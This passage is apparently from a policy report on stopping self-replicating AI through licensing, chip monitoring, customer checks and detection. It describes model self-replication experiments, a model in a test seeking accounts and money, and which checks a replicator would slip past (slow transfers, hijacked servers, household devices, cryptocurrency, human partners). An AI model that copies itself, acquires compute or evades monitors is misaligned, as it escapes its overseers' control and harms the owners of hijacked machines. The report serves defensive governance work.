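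New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and comes closest to registration. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held firms, ownership. The developer does not have to wait for a decision on whether the model is safe. The department's new AI office can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the duties may grow.

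Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such state mandate according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit requirement starts in January 2028 and describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. An audit can show that a developer broke its own safety plan, but by then the model may have been public for months.

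Congress had passed no comparable federal law by the start of December 2026. Several drafts would let the government stop a model, which is weaker than a licence because the developer may proceed until the government intervenes. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

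Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. One permitted ground is that a model is evading its developer's controls, which could describe a model that copies itself. But an order addressed to the developer would do nothing about copies already running elsewhere. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of their AI policy was still unclear.

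Even without a licensing law, the US government has already stopped access to AI models. According to The News International, export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and access returned on 1 July. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that one of them, Claude Fable, was banned over fears that it could help with hacking and terrorism, and that Anthropic had to promise further safeguards.

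### A replicator measured against the limits

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across three borders in the Palisade demonstration, needs one A100 per copy. An A100 performs at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of an H100's speed. The table shows how many such copies a single owner could run without exceeding each proposed limit.

| Proposed limit | Approximate number of H100s | Copies of Qwen3.6-27B below the limit |
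|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s per individual | 8 | 25 |
| 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | 16 | 50 |
| 10^18 operations per second (remote permission required) | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| 10^20 operations per second (inference banned) | 100,000 | 320,000 |

Even the strictest proposal would let one person run 25 copies, and a replicator is unlikely to stay with one owner. If a thousand copies ran on the machines of a thousand strangers, each owner would have only one chip running a copy. *Article II* counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so a large group of cooperating copies would formally be illegal. But no one would be in a position to declare the cluster or apply for permission, and the owners would not know they were part of it.

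Household devices fall even further below any limit. Based on Anthropic's estimate of their output, a botnet would need about 800,000 TV boxes to match 16 H100s, and the 15 boxes that shared one copy of Gemma had about 0.03 per cent of the output of one H100. The treaty's definition of an AI chip includes other hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that a TV box is too slow to qualify.

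Training thresholds work slightly better. The treaty would ban the illustrative run of 5 × 10^24 operations for a model with 27 billion parameters, but that run is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Aguirre's registration rule would also miss it unless the model had learned from a much larger one. Removing a model's refusals through further training on ten million tokens would take only about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/6,000 of the treaty's reporting threshold.

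The treaty also deliberately allows people to keep running existing models. Its inspectors would first determine whether chips were training a new AI or running an old one. A replicator that used a published model would be running an old one, so it would look like permitted use unless the inspectors also asked who had started the model and why.

### What licensing could still achieve

Scher and colleagues accept that the effectiveness of a training control depends on its timing. They write that if a model already exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. Models that can replicate against weak targets already exist. No experiment has yet shown a model that can survive for months against alert defenders while covering its own costs, and licensing large training runs could delay the development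 of such a model.

How long the delay would last depends on whether secret projects succeed and whether political support holds. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates both risks for Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a deal in which the United States and China would control AI chips together. It gives about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project would build AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. These figures come from modelling and judgement, but they suggest that such a regime would be more likely to fail through lost support than through hidden chips.

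Security conditions could have an effect sooner, because an authority could refuse to let training begin until the developer had protected the weights against thieves, dishonest employees and the model itself. The authority could reinstate, as a licence condition, the replication trigger that Anthropic dropped from its own policy, and a competitor could not gain an advantage by ignoring it. These conditions would help only with models whose developers intend to keep the weights private.

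Licensing could also restrict how far a replicator grows inside data centres. Ten thousand copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would need 20,000 H100s, and most chips held in such quantities belong to large operators that a licensing authority can identify. The treaty would go further and move smaller clusters into monitored buildings, where their owners would use them remotely. This would leave fewer chips for copies that had to avoid inspection. However, licensing an operator does not reveal which of the thousands of jobs in its data centre belongs to an intruder, so the restriction works only if the operator also monitors what its chips are doing.

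### Open-weight release

A licensing rule can stop a developer from publishing a model, but regulators cannot recall weights that are already published. The export-control restrictions of June 2026 worked because Anthropic ran its models on machines it controlled. The same restrictions on an open-weight model would have removed the official download page and left every existing copy working. The EU's power to require a model's withdrawal has the same limitation.

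Requiring a license to release models would therefore do nothing about the Qwen models in the Palisade tests. It could still matter for later models, because a criminal who wants to launch a replicator will usually choose the most capable model available. If stronger models stayed on company servers, defenders would have time to prepare for the abilities of models already in circulation.

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but leave existing ones alone. Astral Codex Ten, which defends the plan, calls this a real loss of freedom but argues that companies probably wouldn't give such models away by then anyway. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and the price could reach $10 billion by 2030. According to the same essay, open-weight models should match Claude Fable and Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, within six to twelve months if trends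 hold. A ban that starts in 2030 would probably come years too late to control AI replication.

An earlier licence would face a jurisdictional problem. Astral Codex Ten points out that most open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The US government could forbid American firms to host these models, but it could not stop their publication abroad. The Chinese government could stop it, which is one reason Plan A depends on both countries.

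The authority would also have to judge a model by what people might later build around it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built owed much of its success to a harness that did not exist when the developer released the underlying model. Pre-release tests with a simple harness could easily have cleared that model. A regulator could reduce this risk by making developers offer a model as a hosted service for several months before they publish the weights, because a hosted model can still be withdrawn. It would have to base the rule on measured ability, because a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most of the models that matter here.

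### Costs, enforcement and concentration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against licensing when GPT-4 was the state of the art. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that falling costs will make any licensing threshold ineffective. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then among the best open-source language models, took 384 A100s 60 days, which they priced at less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most, after which too many people could afford one for anyone to police them.

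Scher and colleagues largely accept the premise. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could then train it in about a week. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that reduces the computation needed for training. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would cover more efficient algorithms and methods for training on consumer hardware. This addresses the falling compute requirement but makes the regime far more intrusive, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

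They also object that malicious developers would ignore the law, so governments would have to watch data centres with "increasingly draconian surveillance". Astral Codex Ten replies that chip rules would resemble the existing controls on prescription drugs such as Xanax, with registration and inspection for factories and large buyers. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies. An evader could not easily use ordinary devices instead, since training one leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

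That reply is persuasive for training, where thousands of chips must work closely together, but not for replication, because each copy of a small model can run on its own.

The remaining objection is that licensing could concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect licences to favour the few companies that can afford them, and suspect that some of the lobbying for licensing is meant to achieve this. If thousands of applications depend on one company's model, a flaw in it exposes all of them. They would prefer a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations to build and examine leading models. Smith, who supports licensing, also warns that sprawling rules could entrench a handful of firms.

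New York has tried to spare smaller developers. It now reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, instead of using a compute test as it did before, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, because a small company's published weights can spread as widely as a large one's.

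Plan A would compensate for its ban on open weights by making companies publish the research behind their models and by giving other countries a share of compute. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to share.

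## Monitoring who uses chips and cloud computing

A licensing authority can attach conditions to a data centre's licence, but it can't enforce them without knowing where the chips are, who is using them and what they are running. Compute monitoring is meant to provide this information. Officials can track chips, and cloud providers can identify their customers and report unusually large jobs. Manufacturers can also build chips that stop working when their permission to run expires.

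By December 2026 the US government had introduced a limited customer check, and Congress was close to requiring location checks. Chips with expiring permissions were still only a proposal.

### Origins in the monitoring of training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a developer was keeping to agreed limits on training. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of every training run, and an inspector would later check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Officials would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could train in secret on unknown hardware. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices from the proposal.

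*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument from training limits to regulation in general. It proposed that governments use compute to see who is developing AI, direct resources and enforce rules, and made several suggestions, including a registry of advanced chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that rent out chips: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. It also argues that providers can work out whether a workload is training or inference, and how much compute it has used, mostly from information they already have and without reading the customer's data.

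All three papers were chiefly concerned with large-scale AI development, so the methods they propose can miss a replicator completely.

### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and address, and owners would report each sale or move. Inspectors would compare the list with the chips on site. A missing chip would lead to an investigation and perhaps a halt in sales to that customer. Malaysia has taken a step in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

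Reporting requirements are weak against smuggling because smugglers do not file reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling H100s that are subject to US export controls.

In a location check based on "pings", a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away, allowing for the trip there and back. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check depends on keeping the key secret, because another device with a copy of it could sign the reply from a different place.

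The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports location checks on chips. It concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter smuggling into large data centres, where someone would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of export. Companies could meet this condition with inspections, sworn statements or location pings, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, as CSIS explains in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

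The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

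Its later conduct supports him, though. In December Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and the US Commerce Department can audit the results. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

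Even a perfect location check would do little about replication, because a replicating AI can hijack a chip without moving it. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to monitor the performance of their chips across several sites. It might help because an owner who watches performance may notice unauthorized work.

### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a provider collects a customer's name, identity documents and payment details. If the customer is a company, the provider also asks who owns it. The provider usually keeps the records and shows them to officials on request. If the details are false or the customer is on a prohibited list, the provider refuses or closes the account.

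The US Commerce Department proposed a general duty of this kind in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to finalize the rule on identity checks.

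A narrower rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap in export controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in third countries when they could not buy them. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large volume of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter must look into the data centre's customers, including their indirect owners.

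The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

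The rule counts "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the threshold of 12 million is about 750 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An A100 scores about 5,000, so a customer could run 2,400 copies of Qwen3.6-27B on 2,400 rented A100s before reaching the limit. The limit applies only to customers with ties to the listed countries, so any other customer can rent any number of chips without triggering it.

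WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions the rule's legal basis. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. That bill was still before Congress in December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A court might therefore still find that the rule goes too far.

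Identity checks have a poor record against determined buyers. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to order more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If TSMC can miss that with only a few very large customers, a cloud provider with many small ones will miss much more.

### Reports of large workloads

Identity checks don't reveal what customers do with the computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider would confirm the notice before granting access to enough chips for the training run. The board considers this technically feasible now. To spare smaller users, the requirement would apply only to large training runs at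 first.

If a developer gave no notice, the provider would have to recognise the job for itself. Besides billing records, it could use power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. The board suggests versions that detect tampering, can be fitted to existing hardware and report readings remotely. These devices would show how much energy the chips used and how they communicated over time, but not what the computation was about.

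Those measurements are well suited to finding a training run, in which thousands of chips draw power and exchange data continuously. But a single copy of a small model answering its own prompts produces about the same readings as a customer-service chatbot. Lowering the reporting threshold would fill the reports with ordinary inference jobs, and someone would still have to identify the replicator by other signs.

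Confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields a program from the owner of the machine it runs on, also complicates monitoring. The UN board sees it as a way to verify claims about AI without exposing trade secrets, because two parties can agree on a test, run it on private data and learn only the result. But the same shielding prevents a provider from looking inside a suspicious job, so the provider could judge the job only by its size, timing and network traffic.

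### Chips whose permission expires

The methods above produce records that a person has to act on, whereas on-chip metering would enforce limits automatically. A chip would keep a protected count of its running time or operations and compare it with a digitally signed permission. When the permission ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. To issue one, the licensing authority would need to know only which chip the permission was for and whether the chip's owner was in good standing.

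This arrangement is appealing because a chip stops by default. To switch off a rogue data centre today, someone has to find it and get in. With expiring permissions, the authority would only have to stop renewing them. Aguirre's remote "governor" for large clusters relies on this principle. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The much narrower Chip Security Act would help officials locate a diverted chip but would give them no way to disable it.

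How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on how long each permission lasts. If permissions last a week, a chip can keep running for up to seven days after the authority decides not to renew its permission, and for three and a half days on average. That would be quick enough to interrupt a training run of several months, but it is very slow compared with the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took in the Palisade tests. Hourly permissions would be quicker, but then a brief network failure could stop legitimate work.

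An owner is more likely to notice an intruder on a chip if the permission to use it covers a number of operations rather than a period of time. The intruder's work would use up an allowance of operations, but would not make a time-based permission expire any sooner. Suppose an owner normally uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and has a monthly allowance of operations to match. If an intruder took up the other 60 per cent, the allowance would run out in 12 days, and the owner would have to find out why.

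Nobody has shown that such chips would resist a capable attacker. According to the UN board, expert estimates for developing hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even if the optimistic estimates are right, most chips already in use would lack the feature and take years to replace. Those older chips would still matter, because an A100 from 2020 can already host a replicating model.

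### Following a replicator through these checks

A replicator can rent machines with money it has earned or stolen, hijack servers, or take over household devices. The table shows what each monitoring method would probably detect.

| Source of compute | Registry or location check | Customer check | Workload report | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Nothing unusual | A false or suspicious identity | One customer with a very large job | Nothing until an official objects |
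| Hijacked servers | Nothing unusual | Nothing, since the real customer has passed | Perhaps a change in the customer's usual pattern | Unexplained use, if the chip counts operations |
| Household devices | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Monitors have the best chance of detecting a replicating AI when it rents computing power, because it has to open an account and keep paying. At $1 to $2 an hour for an A100, one copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day, which looks like spending on a student project. A thousand copies on one account would cost at least $24,000 a day, and most providers would want to know more about a new customer who spent that much.

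A replicating AI that paid for cloud computing with a stolen card would be easier to detect, since the card's owner may complain and the bank may then alert the provider. Paying with honestly earned money attracts less attention. The hardest case is an AI with a human partner. A person could start a small company that sells AI services, rent more machines as profits grew, and let the AI manage them. That person would pass an identity check without lying, and the company would look like a lawful customer, though it is debatable whether this counts as autonomous replication.

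When a replicator hijacks a server, the only clue left is that the machine's activity differs from the lawful customer's usual activity. The provider can see some of this difference, but the customer can see more because only the customer knows which jobs it ordered. Customers who pay by the hour for a dedicated machine have little reason to check, because the hijacking doesn't change their bill. Customers on a shared account billed by usage are more likely to complain. In Shavit's design, an inspector could in principle find an unfamiliar model in the chip's snapshots, but not until the inspector read them.

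None of the four methods covers household devices such as TV boxes. No registry lists them, their owners don't rent them, and their chips have no metering. Weak hardware limits what a replicator can do on them. Internet providers, device makers and security companies would have to do any monitoring, and they would look for hostile traffic instead of compute use.

### The dispute over blocking purchases

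Monitoring could have the most effect on rented compute, but participants in a 2024 discussion under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* disagreed about whether a determined authority could stop AIs from renting it. One side argued that it is hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. They also argued that more copies can do more work but are easier to find, and that if governments could cooperate well enough to slow down AI development, they could also cut replicators off from most chips.

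Ryan Greenblatt, who led the Claude 3 Opus experiment on resistance to retraining, doubted that governments could easily lock down legitimate compute, because they would have to control who buys or rents ordinary servers with eight H100s, not only giant clusters. A rough calculation in the discussion supports his focus on servers of that size. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on 20 of them. If it passed 32 kilobytes between servers for each token, a one-gigabyte-per-second link could carry about 30,000 tokens per second. The model would probably run without a purpose-built supercomputer, though the link would be close to its practical limit. Greenblatt also suggested that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20 per cent less likely to work.

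Another participant said that many gaming and data-centre GPUs around the world are untracked, and that some countries would probably keep their rules lax. Someone else had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Those who doubted that replicators could be shut out completely still thought the world could deny them most of the compute supply, and that the replicators' position would worsen as governments handled new chips more carefully. Those who thought payment was easy to block were mainly thinking of AIs that need enough compute to compete with the leading companies. Stopping a replicator from buying ten thousand chips seems feasible, but stopping it from renting one is much harder, and the November 2026 rule does not address that problem. Models were consistently good at obtaining compute in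 RepliBench, which supports the doubters.

Cryptocurrency strengthens their case somewhat. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that it allows anyone to create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification, and that payments are irreversible. This would be useful to an AI, which has no legal identity and cannot lawfully open its own bank account. Under 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, businesses that exchange virtual currency count as money transmitters, but people who only spend it do not. An agent that earns and spends in the same cryptocurrency might therefore never deal with a business that has to identify it.

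A cloud provider can accept cryptocurrency and still require customers to identify themselves. Decentralised compute markets, where owners of spare GPUs rent them to strangers and software handles the matching and payment, are harder to monitor. There may be no intermediary company that regulators could require to check customers, and each owner sees only one small job.

The size of this route is uncertain. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, but they leave open which of these threats are realistic. They also find that decentralised infrastructure has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI, and that its cost compared with ordinary providers needs to be measured better. They add that many projects are decentralised in name only, which helps regulators because they can require a market with a company behind it to check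 its users like any other provider.

### Privacy, small users and the power to switch chips off

Sastry and colleagues warned from the start that badly designed compute controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. The burden depends heavily on how small a user the rules cover. Large developers already employ lawyers and can handle some extra paperwork. But to notice a single AI copy on a rented machine, a government would have to require identification from anyone renting a machine for a dollar an hour. That would burden students, small companies, and people with good reasons to keep their names off a list the government can access. The thresholds in the UN board's model and the November rule spare these users, but a small replicator could also go unnoticed below them.

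Workload data is more sensitive than a customer's name because records of when a company trains models, how many chips it uses and how those chips communicate could reveal its plans to a rival or a foreign government. The UN board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal strategic information. A provider that stores such records for millions of customers also becomes a more valuable target for thieves.

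Expiring permissions are riskier still, because whoever signs them can stop other people's computers. A government might use that power against a political opponent or in a trade dispute, and foreign buyers would have to trust it not to. An attacker who stole the signing key could keep a replicator's chips running or shut down a hospital's. A failure at the licensing server could also shut down chips.

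Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill forbids these mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only bars interpreting the act to require a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A manufacturer could still add either one voluntarily.

Critics think even location checks are risky. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Officials repeatedly said it was secure. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

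The comparison fits expiring permissions much better than it fits a simple ping, which reveals a chip's location but gives nobody access to its data. A government that wanted the power to stop replicators through their chips would first have to persuade the chips' owners that no one else could use that power. The UN board thinks that to do this, several countries would have to audit both the hardware and the software jointly.

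## Detecting a replicating AI

Chips that stop by default are still a proposal, so somebody has to notice a replicator before anyone can act against it. A replicator moves large files and occupies chips. It may also open accounts, spend money, use stolen access keys, and attack machines researchers have set up as bait. Several kinds of organisation could see these signs, but most would see only one or two.

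### Signs and who can see them

Network operators' equipment usually keeps flow records, which list the two addresses in each connection, the time, and the amount of data sent each way. Encryption hides the content but not the amount, so an operator could see 54 GB leave a server without knowing whether it was a model, a backup or a film archive. Investigators who have found one copy of an AI can also use the records to look up where its files came from and where it sent other copies.

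The owner of a machine can see what its chips are doing. A model has to stay in memory to answer promptly, so a copy of Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits takes up 54 of an A100's 80 GB even while it does nothing. If the owner starts a job that needs 40 GB, it will fail, and the owner will probably look for the cause. A replicator is less likely to be noticed on an idle machine, which owners also check least.

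Cloud providers see sign-ups and payments, and an AI without identity documents or money can have trouble with both. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5, which mistook the real internet for part of a simulation, tried to get an account on PyPI, a public registry of software. That required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone service, tried several ways to get money for a paid one without success, then found an email provider that would let it register. Each failure might have looked odd to the company involved, but probably no company saw more than a step or two.

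AI companies can see the queries sent to models they host, and can look for requests that come from unfamiliar addresses or arrive faster than a person could type. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that Anthropic discovered and stopped a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in 2025 only because the hackers used a model on the company's own servers, where it could see several operations per second. But detection can be slow. An access key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer, and anyone who steals it can send queries from that customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

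Queries to an AI company can reveal only agents that depend on a hosted model, because a copy that carries its own weights sends none. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in May 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them robust against active attempts at shutdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

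### How conspicuous a transfer is

Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 54 GB file contains 432 gigabits, so it takes about 7 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 72 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The last column of the table shows a deliberately slow transfer, at roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream.

| File | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 5 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 53 hours |
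| 54 GB (27 billion parameters at 16 bits) | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 24 hours |
| 13.5 GB (27 billion parameters at 4 bits) | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 hours |

Jamieson O'Reilly responded to the Palisade study by objecting that transfers of 100 GB would expose a replicating AI. He is probably right about ordinary office networks. A web server has little reason to send that much data to a machine it has never contacted before, and the transfer would fill a 1 Gbit/s connection for 13 minutes.

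Large thefts do succeed, however. Anthropic reports that criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, over eight times the size of the largest model file in the Palisade tests. A warning that comes a day late may be useless against a thief, who can leave once the data is out, but it may still lead investigators to a replicating AI's new copy, which has to keep running at the other end.

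The objection is even weaker for smaller models, and a replicator can also send its files slowly. An alarm triggered by sudden bursts of traffic would miss a transfer at 5 Mbit/s, although one based on each machine's daily total would still register 54 GB. A replicator that needs 24 hours per transfer can also make only one new copy a day over that connection.

When a new host downloads public weights itself, the flow record shows only a download from a popular website, which is very ordinary traffic for a machine with a large GPU.

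In a home, usually nobody reads the flow records. The internet provider could, but 13.5 GB is less than many video games, and a household uploading that much may just be backing up photos. The traffic between $55 TV boxes that share one model is conspicuous, but it would probably go unnoticed too, because their owners have no security team.

### False alarms

Any sign that honest customers also produce will generate false alarms, and honest customers vastly outnumber replicators. Suppose a cloud provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to replicators. Its test catches 99 per cent of replicators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers. The test will probably flag all ten replicators, along with about 10,000 honest customers, so only about one alert in a thousand is genuine. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, or most of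 a working year for one person.

A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that honest customers who show one sign are no more likely than other honest customers to show the other. The table is based on the assumption that all the signs are equally accurate.

| Signs required | Replicators flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
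| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Before any test, the odds that a given account belongs to a replicator are 1 to 100,000. A replicator has a 99 per cent chance of showing each sign and an honest customer has a 1 per cent chance, so each sign an account shows multiplies the odds by 99. Two signs bring the odds to about 1 to 10, and a third brings them to almost 10 to 1.

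Truly independent signs are hard to find. A customer who installs a language model for a legitimate project downloads a large file and then puts a heavy load on a GPU, so those two signs tend to occur together. If 30 per cent of the honest customers who showed the first sign also showed the second, the provider would have 3,000 false alarms left, rather than the 100 expected if the signs were independent. A large download combined with repeated failed logins on strangers' machines would work much better, because few honest projects produce both.

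Requiring more signs also lets more replicators through. If each sign catches 70 per cent of replicators, a provider that requires two signs will find about five in ten replicators, and one that requires three will find three or four. Nobody can say which rates are realistic, because they have to come from laboratory replicators. In May 2026, according to Futurism, O'Reilly knew of no case outside a laboratory in which malware had copied itself with a locally run language model.

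Security teams can raise the share of alerts that are correct by looking for intruders of every kind. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that an AI agent uses the same techniques as a human, and that "the controls that stop one stop the other." If intruders of all kinds controlled 1,000 of the million accounts, one in eleven alerts from the original single test would be correct. But a team that mistakes a replicating AI for an ordinary break-in may clean one machine and never look for the other copies.

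There is one good example of combined signs exposing an AI intruder. In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the company that runs the model repository. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and detected the intrusion only by correlating several alerts. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the days it would normally take.

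Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the attack data failed because hosted models refused to process it. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The same model later directed the spread across imitation Android devices in Anthropic's tests. File scanning is another obvious use for such tools, but it has the theoretical limits of all malware detection, and a scan that recognised a published weights file would also flag every honest user of the model.

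### Decoy machines

A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks like a worthwhile target but has no legitimate users. Researchers record everything that contacts it. Legitimate activity therefore causes almost no false alarms, but ordinary malware and automated scanners probe decoys all the time. To distinguish an AI from these, researchers can add an unfamiliar obstacle, because a language model reads the error message and tries something else instead of failing the same way each time, as a fixed script does.

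Decoys work better the more widely a replicator searches. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one. If one machine in every thousand were a decoy, a replicator that chose 9,000 machines at random would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing every decoy (0.999^9,000). One that tried only ten would miss them 99 per cent of the time. Decoys are therefore much more likely to catch a replicator that scans broadly than one that moves between a few machines it already has passwords for.

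Companies can improve the ratio by putting decoys inside their own networks. Guan and colleagues' simulated company had 33 hosts. With three decoys added, a worm that attacked half of the 36 machines in random order would hit at least one decoy 89 per cent of the time.

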